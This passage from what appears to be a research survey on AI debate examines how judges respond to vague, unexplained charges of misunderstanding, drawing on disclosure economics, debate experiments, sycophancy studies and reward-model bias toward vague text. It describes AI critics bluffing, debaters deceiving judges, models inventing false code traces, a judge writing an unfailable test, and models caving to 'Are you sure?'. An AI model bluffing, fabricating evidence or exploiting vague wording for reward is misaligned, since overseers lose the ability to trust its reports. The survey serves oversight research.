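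In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many, and the buyer can count them after the sale. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, the buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller discloses, so the seller does best by disclosing everything.

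Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows the same unravelling with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, people will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then prefers to reveal, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45. This repeats until people assume that a silent student has a 2.0.

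Milgrom reached the same conclusion with a different example, a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. He calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". A buyer who understands what the salesman wants can adopt it without any past experience of him. This makes it useful to a debate judge who has never seen the critic before. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the argument to people using AI systems, and lists evidence-gated prompting and provenance traces among the ways they can elicit verifiable output.

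For a judge, the strength of the objection corresponds to the number of apples. A critic who says "this misreads Table 2" has committed to at least some error in the reading of that table. A fully skeptical judge would assume the least damaging error that fits those words, perhaps a rounding mistake that doesn't affect the conclusion. A critic who only alleges a misunderstanding has committed to even less. Grossman's example of such a statement is a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". He asks what "best" means, since the claim isn't detailed enough to verify easily.

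Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then presents the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those presented. This suggests a way to treat the extra charges that critics add at the end of a substantiated one. If a critic with a 150-word limit explains two errors in the drug argument and adds that "there are many other misunderstandings", the judge should assume that none of the others is stronger than the weaker of the two. (This assumes that all of them are about equally easy to explain.)

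The worst-case reading requires that the critic knows the explanation and can give it with little effort, that the judge can check it, and that the judge knows the critic has it. Milgrom acknowledges that the last condition is demanding. In his basic model, the buyer can effectively verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

A debater who says "you misunderstood me" comes close to meeting the conditions, because saying what one meant is usually easy. If the debater won't explain, the judge has good reason to assume that no better reading exists. It is much less clear that a critic who senses a problem in a clinical trial meets the conditions.

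Judges also have to be skeptical for this to work. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in the laboratory and found that many receivers weren't skeptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

### When good critics stay vague

Explaining usually has some disadvantage for the critic, who may have to use scarce words on it or give the proposer a target. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that even a fixed disclosure cost stops the unravelling. In Smith's version of the model, a person discloses only if their value is above some threshold T. Someone at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so T minus the cost equals the average value of everyone below T.

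Suppose the burden of sending a transcript is equivalent to losing 0.3 grade points. If grades are spread evenly from 2.0 upward, students below a threshold of 2.6 stay silent, and people correctly assume that a silent student has about 2.3 instead of 2.0. If the burden rises to 0.5 points, the threshold rises to 3.0 and people assume a silent student has about 2.5. If it reaches 1.0 or more, nobody sends a transcript.

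Verrecchia later found an effect in the other direction. According to Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it harms a firm more. So a judge can be somewhat harsher on a vague critic whose evidence would have been exact figures, such as death rates, than on one whose evidence could only have been suggestive.

In this model, the people who stay silent still have the weaker cases. But Smith notes that the model is commonly criticized for assuming that the cost of disclosure doesn't depend on the value of what people disclose. In a debate it might, since a subtle statistical error could invalidate the whole drug trial and take pages to explain, while a trivial one takes a line. If serious errors are usually harder to explain, a judge who treats vagueness as a sign of weakness will dismiss some of the best objections.

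Unravelling also stops if the speaker may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would affect the share price but not future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Suppose a quarter of the students have lost their transcripts and can't prove it. The threshold in Smith's formula is then about 2.67. Half the silent students are hiding grades below that, and the other half lost their transcripts and average 3.0. The students hiding low grades benefit from being mistaken for those who lost their transcripts.

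*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller's quality test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller reports the result only when it shows high quality, so buyers can't be sure that silence means low quality.

Smith points out that the same model covers someone who has the information but can't credibly convey it, such as an honest critic who sees a misunderstanding but can't put it into words. In the Bayesian example, critics were in this position for 10% of the real misunderstandings in one case and 60% in the other. The more common this is, the more believable a bluffer's unexplained claim becomes.

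The opposing debater may not supply what the critic leaves out. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, senders may disclose less because others are disclosing, and an extra sender can leave the receiver worse off. When concealing information is costly instead, one sender's disclosure can encourage another's. So it may matter a good deal whether the rules of a debate penalize vagueness.

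### How large a penalty has to be

Grossman also proposes that sellers offer a warranty when explanation is too expensive. A lawyer could spend hours describing past cases to a client, or could say "Pay me $1,000 if I lose and $10,000 if I win." The offer needs far less explaining, and it costs a good lawyer less than a bad one because the good lawyer expects to lose less often. But the client must be able to observe the result afterwards.

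A debate can make a charge of misunderstanding something like a warranty by deducting points from the critic if the judge rejects it. Suppose an upheld charge earns 1 point, a rejected charge loses *c* points, and making no charge earns 0. If the judge upholds a critic's charges with probability *q*, the critic expects to earn *q* − (1 − *q*)*c* points from each one. The critic therefore expects to gain from making a charge only if *c* is less than *q*/(1 − *q*).

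Any penalty above 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 deters a bluffer whose charges the judge upholds one time in five. An honest critic whose charges the judge upholds half the time still speaks while the penalty is below 0.5/0.5 = 1. A penalty between 0.25 and 1 therefore deters the bluffer but not the honest critic. At 0.5, for example, a charge earns the honest critic 0.25 on average and loses the bluffer 0.2.

If the judge upholds both critics equally often, their limits are the same and no penalty can separate them. This is a serious problem for bare charges because the honest critic and the bluffer use the same nine words, so a judge who rules on the words alone can't uphold one more often than the other. The difference between 0.2 and 0.5 has to come from something else, such as the judge checking the study or asking a follow-up question. If the judge upholds fluent bluffers more often than hesitant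 honest critics, a penalty drives out the honest critics first.

The calculation also assumes that a silent critic scores 0, which is often false in a debate that one side must lose. If a silent critic loses the debate and scores −1, a bluff only has to beat −1, and the penalty needed to deter the bluffer rises from 0.25 to 1.5. The honest critic will still speak until the penalty reaches 3. A critic who is already losing will therefore bluff unless the penalty makes a failed bluff considerably worse than an ordinary loss.

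A penalty can also make critics explain more, if they are able to. Suppose the honest critic raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 by explaining a real error. The explanation adds 0.4 points for the extra successes and saves 0.4*c* in penalties. It is therefore worth up to 0.4 points of effort without a penalty, and up to 0.6 with a penalty of *c* = 0.5.

### No credit, less credit or a lost debate

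The mildest penalty for a bare charge is to ignore it, much as a court may disregard a vague objection. In the Bayesian example, the judge's estimate would then stay at 30%. Disbelieving the charge would instead lower the estimate to 8% if critics can nearly always explain themselves. A judge who doesn't know how often critics can explain can reasonably leave the estimate alone.

Giving unexplained claims of misunderstanding no credit makes bluffing useless if the judge always applies the rule correctly. But a model still risks nothing by bluffing, so training can reinforce the habit even if the judge wrongly gives credit only one time in fifty.

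If the judge subtracts credit, the critic can lose points by making the attempt. The judge could subtract points only when the charge turns out to be wrong, as in the calculation above, or whenever the critic fails to explain it. The second rule is easier to apply because the judge only has to read the charge, but it also penalizes critics who are right. In the example, critics would lose points for 30 true warnings per 1,000 debates if they can explain 90% of real misunderstandings, and for 180 if they can explain 40%. Critics who expect the deduction will stop giving those warnings, and the judge will have no reason to look again at the proposer's answer.

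The harshest penalty is to make the critic lose the debate. This strongly deters bluffing unless the critic already expects to lose. It also gives the proposer a win that the proposer's argument may not deserve. If every real misunderstanding changes the answer, the judge would endorse a wrong answer after about 8% of unexplained claims of misunderstanding in the first case and 34% in the second.

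The second figure is alarming if the verdict is used in training, because the proposer would receive full reward for a misreading that the critic had noticed. An automatic loss seems defensible only when an honest debater would almost certainly have explained, such as when the judge asks a debater what they meant by their own words and gets no answer.

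## How human and model judges respond to unexplained challenges

An unexplained claim of misunderstanding counts against the critic only if the judge notices that the explanation is missing. Suppose the judge in the drug debate asks what the proposer misread, and the critic replies with a fluent paragraph about how complicated clinical trials are. The judge has to realize that this doesn't answer the question. People often miss such evasions, and some model judges check an answer less once a critic has spoken. Most of the research tests something close to an unexplained claim of misunderstanding, but not exactly that. The experiments that directly test unexplained challenges measure whether the challenged model gives in, not whether a third party believes the challenger.

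### Listeners who miss an unanswered question

*The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four experiments on speakers who avoid a question by answering a different one. Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* (2012) describes the basic design. The researchers recorded a speaker answering a question about universal healthcare, then attached the same recording to three different questions, including the original. Any difference in how listeners rated the speaker therefore had to come from the question.

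Listeners often failed to notice when the speaker answered a question similar to the one asked, and they didn't rate the speaker any lower for it. They did notice when the healthcare answer followed a question about the War on Terror, and according to The Jury Expert, they then rated the speaker as untrustworthy, dishonest and unlikable. Rogers and Norton attribute the difference to people usually listening to judge whether they like and trust the speaker, while assuming that the speaker is trying to answer.

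Fluency also mattered. Listeners preferred speakers who smoothly answered a similar question over speakers who answered the actual question but stumbled. A bluffing critic who talks smoothly about the complexity of trials might therefore make a better impression than an honest critic who has found the problem in the drug study but explains the death rates clumsily.

Medical Xpress' *Artful dodgers* (2011) reports that 39% of listeners recognized the dodge when they only heard the question, and 88% did when its text stayed visible during the answer. Telling listeners to check whether the answer was relevant also helped. In a debate, the judge's question ("What did the proposer misread?") could stay on the screen next to the critic's reply. This would be easy to do, although about one listener in eight still missed the dodge with the question visible.

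A dodge is similar to a bare charge, but not the same. The speaker in the recording said a good deal about healthcare, while the drug critic's nine words have so little content that the lack of an explanation may be easier to spot. A debate judge can also reread the transcript. Both differences suggest that judges would do better than 39%. But most people know roughly what an answer to a political question should look like. A weak judge may not know what an explanation of a statistical error looks like, and could accept "it is far more nuanced" as one.

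### Human judges and evidence they can't see

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) studied a setting closer to AI debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters had read a science-fiction story and argued over a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only what the debaters chose to reveal. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software verified and highlighted. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could question the debaters, and decided whether to continue. Nineteen people took part, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

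Judges reached the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, and they deceived judges in 40% of those cases. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judge accuracy did not differ significantly between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 gave fewer quotations than the humans and often repeated them, and judges rated it worse at responding to its opponent.

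The researchers then classified the judges' mistakes, about 25 in debates and 25 in consultancies, so four percentage points correspond to a single case. A mistake could have several causes. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debates this rarely matters, because the opponent can quote what the other side leaves out. The debate mistakes had other causes:

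| Cause of the judge's mistake | Share of mistaken debates | Share of mistaken consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest speaker didn't use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest speaker | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest speaker played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debaters didn't respond to each other | 21% | 0% |
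| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

None of these categories is specific to unexplained charges, and the low figure for rhetoric and style suggests that empty but impressive talk wasn't the main problem. But the debaters were skilled and knew that a judge could always ask for evidence. The two kinds of early stopping are more worrying, because a judge who reads "the proposer has misunderstood the story", changes sides and immediately ends the debate never finds out whether the critic could have explained the charge.

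Asking a follow-up question would have lowered a judge's score only slightly. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round that raised that confidence by two percentage points. Judges still stopped too early, and the researchers suspect that the time and effort of another round put them off. Penalizing vague critics therefore won't help much if the judge is too tired to ask the follow-up question.

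One debate shows what good questions can do. The question was why a Russian spy, Pashkov, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A said that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, which was correct, and Debater B said that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave A's answer only a 30% chance. The judge asked A why an ambulance mattered to the story and how A knew that a "fat little Russian" in one quotation was Pashkov. A answered both questions with quotations. B remarked that the ambulance's relevance was unclear and that A's argument didn't have much content, but didn't say what was wrong with A's evidence. The judge moved to 60% for A, asked for more, and finished at 99%, noting that B had contested none of A's evidence. So B's unexplained dismissal earned no credit, at least from this judge. In a consultancy on the same question, with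 a consultant defending the wrong answer, the judge didn't reach the right one. (Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so they don't show how judges usually behave.)

The participants also traded advice in regular feedback sessions. They recommended that judges name the lines they want to see instead of asking for "more evidence", and that judges confront a consultant with their own case for the opposite answer. Asking a consultant for evidence *against* the other answer works better than asking for evidence in its favor, which often fails because a dishonest consultant can say there is none. By the same reasoning, the judge in the drug case should ask "Which figure did the proposer misread, and what is the right reading?" instead of inviting the critic to say more, which lets it produce another paragraph about nuance.

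It is less clear that letting judges ask questions improves accuracy overall. In pilot debates where they couldn't, judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up, and debaters could be baited into arguing the same points repeatedly. But Elasky and colleagues let a model judge ask questions between rounds and found no significant effect on accuracy.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a person reviews a model's claim by checking parts of it. Clarifying questions can guide later checks, but only a passed check counts as evidence for the claim, and each check must have a known chance of exposing an error. In the paper's example, a conference schedule must meet many requirements, and checking one at random exposes a conflict at least occasionally. Suppose the drug argument relies on 20 figures and the proposer misread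 one. A judge who hears only an unexplained charge and checks a figure at random will find the error one time in 20. If the critic says "this misreads Table 2" and the argument takes four figures from that table, the chance rises to one in four.

Human judges in these debates also developed a norm of turning sharply against anyone caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. This norm does little against unexplained charges of misunderstanding, which contain hardly anything a judge could catch as a lie. Judges could also help a bluffing critic by trusting claims that go unrefuted. Debaters quoted the story less than consultants did (362 characters per round against 402), and Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate needs less evidence because it gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it. That is reasonable for a specific claim, but a proposer can't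 easily refute a charge that doesn't say what they got wrong, and a judge who treats the failure as a concession will reward the critic for being vague.

### When people and models judge the same kind of debate

Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, described earlier, tested judges who already had an opinion, unlike the judges of the science-fiction debates. The researchers wrote ten pairs of opposing claims about each of ten topics. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 human judges were each in one of five conditions and saw at most one debate. They gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after reading.

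The debates improved people's accuracy on the claim under debate, and may also have helped with related claims. People who read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic were right 58.4% of the time. That was slightly more often than people who answered about the claim they had read, but not significantly better than guessing.

People were right more often when they were more confident. After a debate, 61.3% of individual judgments were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. Groups were most accurate, at 65.3%, when members voted without discussing the debate and the researchers weighted each vote by confidence. Voting would help if an unexplained challenge fooled only some judges, but not if the same expert-sounding phrase worked on nearly all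 of them.

Models were much less consistent. Without any induced belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would get by guessing. One possible reason is that models often knew the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be confused by it.

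The researchers also gave models true or false general beliefs through their instructions. With false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. With true beliefs, it rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. This judge seemed to take from each debate whatever supported its assigned belief, so an unexplained charge would especially help the side it already favored. However, the instructions told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the arguments were strong enough, so some of this effect may come from the model following the first instruction.

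Another part of the experiment is closer to bare disagreement. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate, gave their answers, and then discussed them. Judges in the minority changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Being outnumbered seems to have mattered more than being right, since minority judges gave up a correct answer somewhat more often (25.8%) than they corrected a wrong one (17.7%). In panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up a correct answer less often (18.7%) than they corrected a wrong one (25.8%). But the judges shared reasons with each other, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of disagreement alone.

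The experiments show how much a judge's starting belief and companions can matter, but they did not compare explained charges with unexplained ones. Testing the effect of the drug critic's nine words would require two versions of the same debate that differ only in whether the critic explains the charge.

### A critic's words as something to check

Elasky and colleagues provide the best evidence on how model judges respond to a critic's disagreement. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's answer, which was either a program or a solution to a visual logic puzzle. The judge saw the full problem and answer, so in principle it could always check whether the critic was right.

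They measured success by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a lazy judge. The calculation starts with the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". For each one, precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Suppose 70 of 100 programs are correct and the judge approves all 100. The judge's accuracy is 70%. The "correct" verdict has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.82. The judge never gives the "incorrect" verdict, so the F1 for that verdict is 0 and the macro-F1 is about 0.41.

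The researchers also had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' verdicts and label whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program on an example. The last column below gives the share of the judges' *correct* verdicts that involved such checking, first in consultancy and then in debate.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts with checking |
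|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes in macro-F1 are too small to distinguish from zero. The first gain shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, because the original prompt had made the judge worse at consultancy. In the three successful pairings, most of the benefit came from judges endorsing wrong answers less often, in 7 to 10 fewer cases per hundred. They rejected right answers about as often as before.

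In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges usually treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself, which is the only way an unexplained charge can persuade them. But they did the same when critics gave details, so better explanations alone wouldn't have made these debates succeed. A single model produced the labels, and no person has checked a sample of them, although a fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be a labelling error.

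In one condition, the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening stance, without any later speeches. The gpt-oss judge did some checking for 16% of its correct verdicts in this condition, compared with 67% when it saw the answer alone. In the one gpt-oss debate that the researchers reproduce in full, the critic's opening stance was just "DISAGREE". If its other openings were as short, an unexplained stance was enough to make this judge check less. However, this isn't a direct test of unexplained disagreement, because the gpt-oss critic agreed with the proposer in 82% of debates. The judge may mostly have checked less because nobody objected. The critic's stance also didn't improve or clearly harm the judge's macro-F1, which suggests that the judge wasn't simply deferring to it.

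In that gpt-oss debate, the proposer correctly accused the critic of a misunderstanding. The task was to find the smallest number of grid points that must be blocked to seal off every point within a distance *n* of the origin. The proposer's program found the smallest power of two that is at least *n* and multiplied it by four. After its one-word opening, the critic claimed that the program just multiplied *n* by four and therefore printed 12 for a distance of 3. The program actually prints 16, which is the correct answer. The proposer replied that "the critic's argument rests on a misunderstanding of the source code" and substantiated the charge by going through the code line by line. The judge could confirm it by reading the program.

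The judge did so, and then declared the program correct with 99% confidence, but the program was wrong. The judge had even tested a distance of 10, for which the program prints 64 and the correct answer is 56. But it had written down 64 as the expected answer, apparently taking it from the proposer's own formula, so the test could not have failed. The critic's unexplained "DISAGREE" was therefore right, though its explanation was false. The judge checked that explanation carefully and still reached the wrong verdict, because refuting a specific objection doesn't show that the program is correct.

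A debate about a different program succeeded because the critic gave the judge a fact it could use. The program was supposed to build a tree whose branch sizes add up to a requested total, and to say "No" when the total is impossible. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for *n* points is 2*n* − 1, but the program accepted anything from *n* upward. The judge worked this out again for itself, then tried a test neither debater had suggested, a tree with three points and a total of 3. The program should have said "No", because the smallest possible total for three points is 5.

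Critics can also invent details. They wrongly rejected a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates, and most of the reviewed cases contained a false step-by-step trace. In one case, the trace omitted the step that lowers a counter at the end of each loop. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same trace. False rejections were rare on the logic puzzles (0.8% to 1.7%), probably because an invented rule is easy to compare with the worked examples. Requiring an explanation is much more useful when the judge can easily test it, for instance by running the program.

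These judges' instructions already discouraged them from crediting vague objections. To reject a program, they needed a specific input and a trace showing the wrong output, and the prompt warned that "this looks like it could fail" wasn't enough. When the researchers removed these instructions along with some others, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 in debate barely changed (83.3 before, 84.7 after). The gpt-oss judge's fell from 78.7 to 73.2, partly because it more often gave its verdict in the wrong format. Telling a judge to insist on specifics also doesn't guarantee that it will handle them well. In some debates, the demand for a counterexample seems to have led the Qwen judge to make one up. It once rejected a correct program for corrupting a list in a situation that the previous line of code ruled out.

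More turns didn't help much either. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the speeches after the critic's opening. This may be a reason not to add a turn just to make a critic elaborate. But critics in those pairings could already give their reasons in the opening, and a critic who had given none might have more to add.

### "Are you sure?"

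The most direct experiments on unexplained challenges involve a user and a model rather than a debate. In *Are You Sure? Challenging LLMs Leads to Performance Drops in the FlipFlop Experiment*, Laban and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks and challenged their answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17% between their first and final answers.

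Accuracy falls because the experimenters challenged right and wrong answers alike, as a bluffing critic would, so the challenge gave the model no information about which answers were wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 two-option questions right and then, when challenged, switches at random half the time. It keeps 40 of its 80 right answers and corrects 10 of its 20 wrong ones, ending with 50 right. "Are you sure?" would be useful from a critic who said it only when the answer was wrong.

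These models are now several generations old, so the 46% is weak evidence about current ones. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a user's rebuttal if it contained detailed reasoning, even when the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. This suggests that critics who explain their challenges have an advantage, as they should, but it also means that invented explanations can work. Casual feedback also swayed models more than formal critique did, even when the casual feedback gave no justification, so an unexplained challenge can succeed if it is phrased casually.

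In both experiments, the challenged model had given the original answer, so it was more like a proposer who gives in than a judge who believes the critic. Giving in may reflect a trained habit of pleasing the user, and a judge has no user to please in quite the same way. Some debate rules prevent proposers from giving in. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, for example, debaters couldn't switch positions during a debate, so a critic could never win by making the proposer back down.

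Kim and Khashabi also found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user raised it as a follow-up than when they evaluated both arguments at once. A judge who reads the proposer's argument and the critic's unexplained charge together may therefore resist the charge better than a model that has already answered and then receives it from its user. Developers who use a chat model as a judge can apply this by presenting the whole exchange in a single prompt, rather than letting the judge announce a provisional verdict and then passing on the critic's complaint as if it came from the user.

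## Reward models' preference for vague text

A reward model reads a text and returns a number, without first writing out its reasoning or checking a claim, as a chat model judging a debate can. It may stand in for a human judge, so it matters whether it scores an unexplained claim of misunderstanding higher than people would. Existing tests cover answers to questions, not critiques. In these tests, reward models often scored a vague answer above a specific one that people preferred.

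### From two scores to a preference

A reward model scores each response to a question separately. Developers usually turn two scores into a preference with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If the responses score *s*₁ and *s*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the substantiated charge about the drug study scores 2 and the bare charge scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the substantiated one. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%.

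Developers train the model on many pairs of responses in which a person has picked one. They adjust the model until the formula gives those picks a high probability. The pairs record what people chose but not why, so if the chosen responses tend to share a surface feature, the model can learn to give higher scores for the feature itself.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train several popular reward models. When only one of the two responses contained technical jargon, people had chosen that one 54.4% of the time. A model that learned only this would add about 0.18 points for jargon, because a difference of 0.18 gives 54.4% in the formula. Even this small bonus would make the jargon-filled response win every comparison between two otherwise equal responses,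 because the higher score wins by any margin. A slight preference in the training data can therefore become a strong preference in the model.

### Pairs that differ in vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For example, a vague answer to a question about the benefits of exercise might be that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being, while a specific answer might be that it reduces fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

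Ordinary vague and specific answers differ in many other ways, so to isolate the effect of vagueness, the researchers had GPT-4o write an answer and then rewrite it to sound comprehensive without giving much detail. GPT-4o then rewrote the vague version to be concrete again, at roughly the same length. The researchers compared the two rewrites, not the original, so that any quirks GPT-4o adds when rewriting should appear in both.

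To test vagueness, the researchers used 100 questions about language-processing research, 78 written by people and 22 generated by a model. They chose scientific questions because these call for detailed answers, so a preference for vague answers would be a clear flaw. Paid annotators judged the answer pairs for the other four features, but judging vagueness required expertise, so three of the researchers voted on those pairs. After they removed ties and votes with no majority, 98 pairs remained. The reported agreement rate of 85.7% implies that the vote was unanimous on 56 pairs and two to one on the other 42. The voters knew the purpose of the experiment, which could have made them harsher on vague answers than other experts would be.

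The researchers then ran the pairs through four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, and three general-purpose language models acting as evaluators (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The evaluators saw both answers at once and picked the better one or declared a tie.

The paper prints a pair of answers to the question of how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer discusses particular kinds of models and how to adapt them to ambiguous dialogues. The vague answer calls the field multifaceted and has headings such as "Ongoing Challenges" with little under them. Most human voters preferred the specific answer, but the preference model picked the vague one. However, the vague answer is also a bulleted list, while the specific one is prose. The reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of the pairs that tested structure,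 so their preference for lists may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

### Skew and miscalibration

The researchers calculated two figures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from the majority human vote. Ten invented pairs show how they work:

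| Pair | Vague score minus specific score | Model prefers | People prefer | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | Vague | Vague | Yes |
| 2 | +0.9 | Vague | Specific | No |
| 3 | +0.8 | Vague | Specific | No |
| 4 | +0.4 | Vague | Specific | No |
| 5 | +0.3 | Vague | Specific | No |
| 6 | +0.1 | Vague | Specific | No |
| 7 | −0.2 | Specific | Vague | No |
| 8 | −0.5 | Specific | Specific | Yes |
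| 9 | −0.7 | Specific | Specific | Yes |
| 10 | −1.1 | Specific | Specific | Yes |

The model prefers the vague answer in six of the ten pairs, so its skew is 60%. People prefer it in two, so the human skew is 20% and the skew difference is 40 percentage points. The model and the people disagree on pairs 2 to 7, so miscalibration is 60%.

The ideal skew is the human figure, not zero, because people sometimes have good reason to prefer the broader answer. But matching the human skew isn't enough. If this model preferred the vague answer only in pairs 9 and 10, its skew would also be 20%, but it would disagree with people on four pairs. Both measures also ignore the size of the score gap, so pair 6 counts as much as pair 1. The gap usually matters in training, because a response that scores much higher gets more reward.

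On the real vagueness pairs, the reward models had a skew of about 61% and a miscalibration of more than 50%. A coin toss would give a miscalibration of about 50%, so the reward models predicted the human vote on these pairs no better than chance.

The three evaluators also favored vague answers more often than people did. Their preferences differed most from people's on vagueness and length. Bharadwaj and colleagues plot these results but do not give figures for vagueness, so it is hard to tell whether the evaluators did better or worse than the reward models.

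The researchers also calculated the correlation between each feature and being preferred, on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people mildly disliked the features and the model moderately favored them. For length alone, the correlation was −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the model.

### Why vague text might score well

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people penalize vague statements less in the training data because such statements are harder to falsify. An annotator can open the drug study and find that "deaths fell from 5% to 4%" is wrong, but has nothing specific to check in "the study is far more nuanced." If annotators mark down the errors they find, specific answers will lose more points than vague ones, and a reward model could learn to prefer the vague ones.

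This explanation is plausible, but the paper's own counts are evidence against it. People chose a specific response over a vague one in 45.8% of the 2,500 training pairs, and the vague one over the specific one in only 2.1%. A reward model trained on these choices should score vague responses much lower. However, the counts may be misleading, because GPT-4o labelled the responses and its instructions identified which one people had chosen. It may have labelled a response vague partly because people had rejected it. The falsifiability explanation therefore remains a guess, and reward models may favor some vague answers partly because they are formatted as lists.

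### Training the preference away

To reduce the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on 1,000 new pairs in which the vague response was always the worse one. They made these from existing pairs in which neither response was vague, using GPT-4o to rewrite only the rejected response to make it vague. For the other features they used between 500 and 1,000 pairs, sometimes supplemented with examples from ordinary conversations.

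Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the skew difference between models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Vagueness improved the most, with miscalibration falling by 22.7 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0) and skew by 29.8 points (16.5 to 43.2), to about 31%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

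Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, by 4.7 and 3.8 points, although both increases could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models had not originally favored those features more than people did. Training on a combined set of 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness lowered the skew for vagueness to 38.5%, a smaller improvement than training on vagueness alone.

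The test was fairly easy for this method because GPT-4o followed the same instructions for making text vague in both the training and test pairs. The models may have learned to recognize only GPT-4o's style of vagueness, and a critic trained against such a model could learn a different one.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can shift training pressure toward others. Expressed confidence is an obvious candidate because reward models also treat it as a sign of quality.

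### Confident wording is a separate problem

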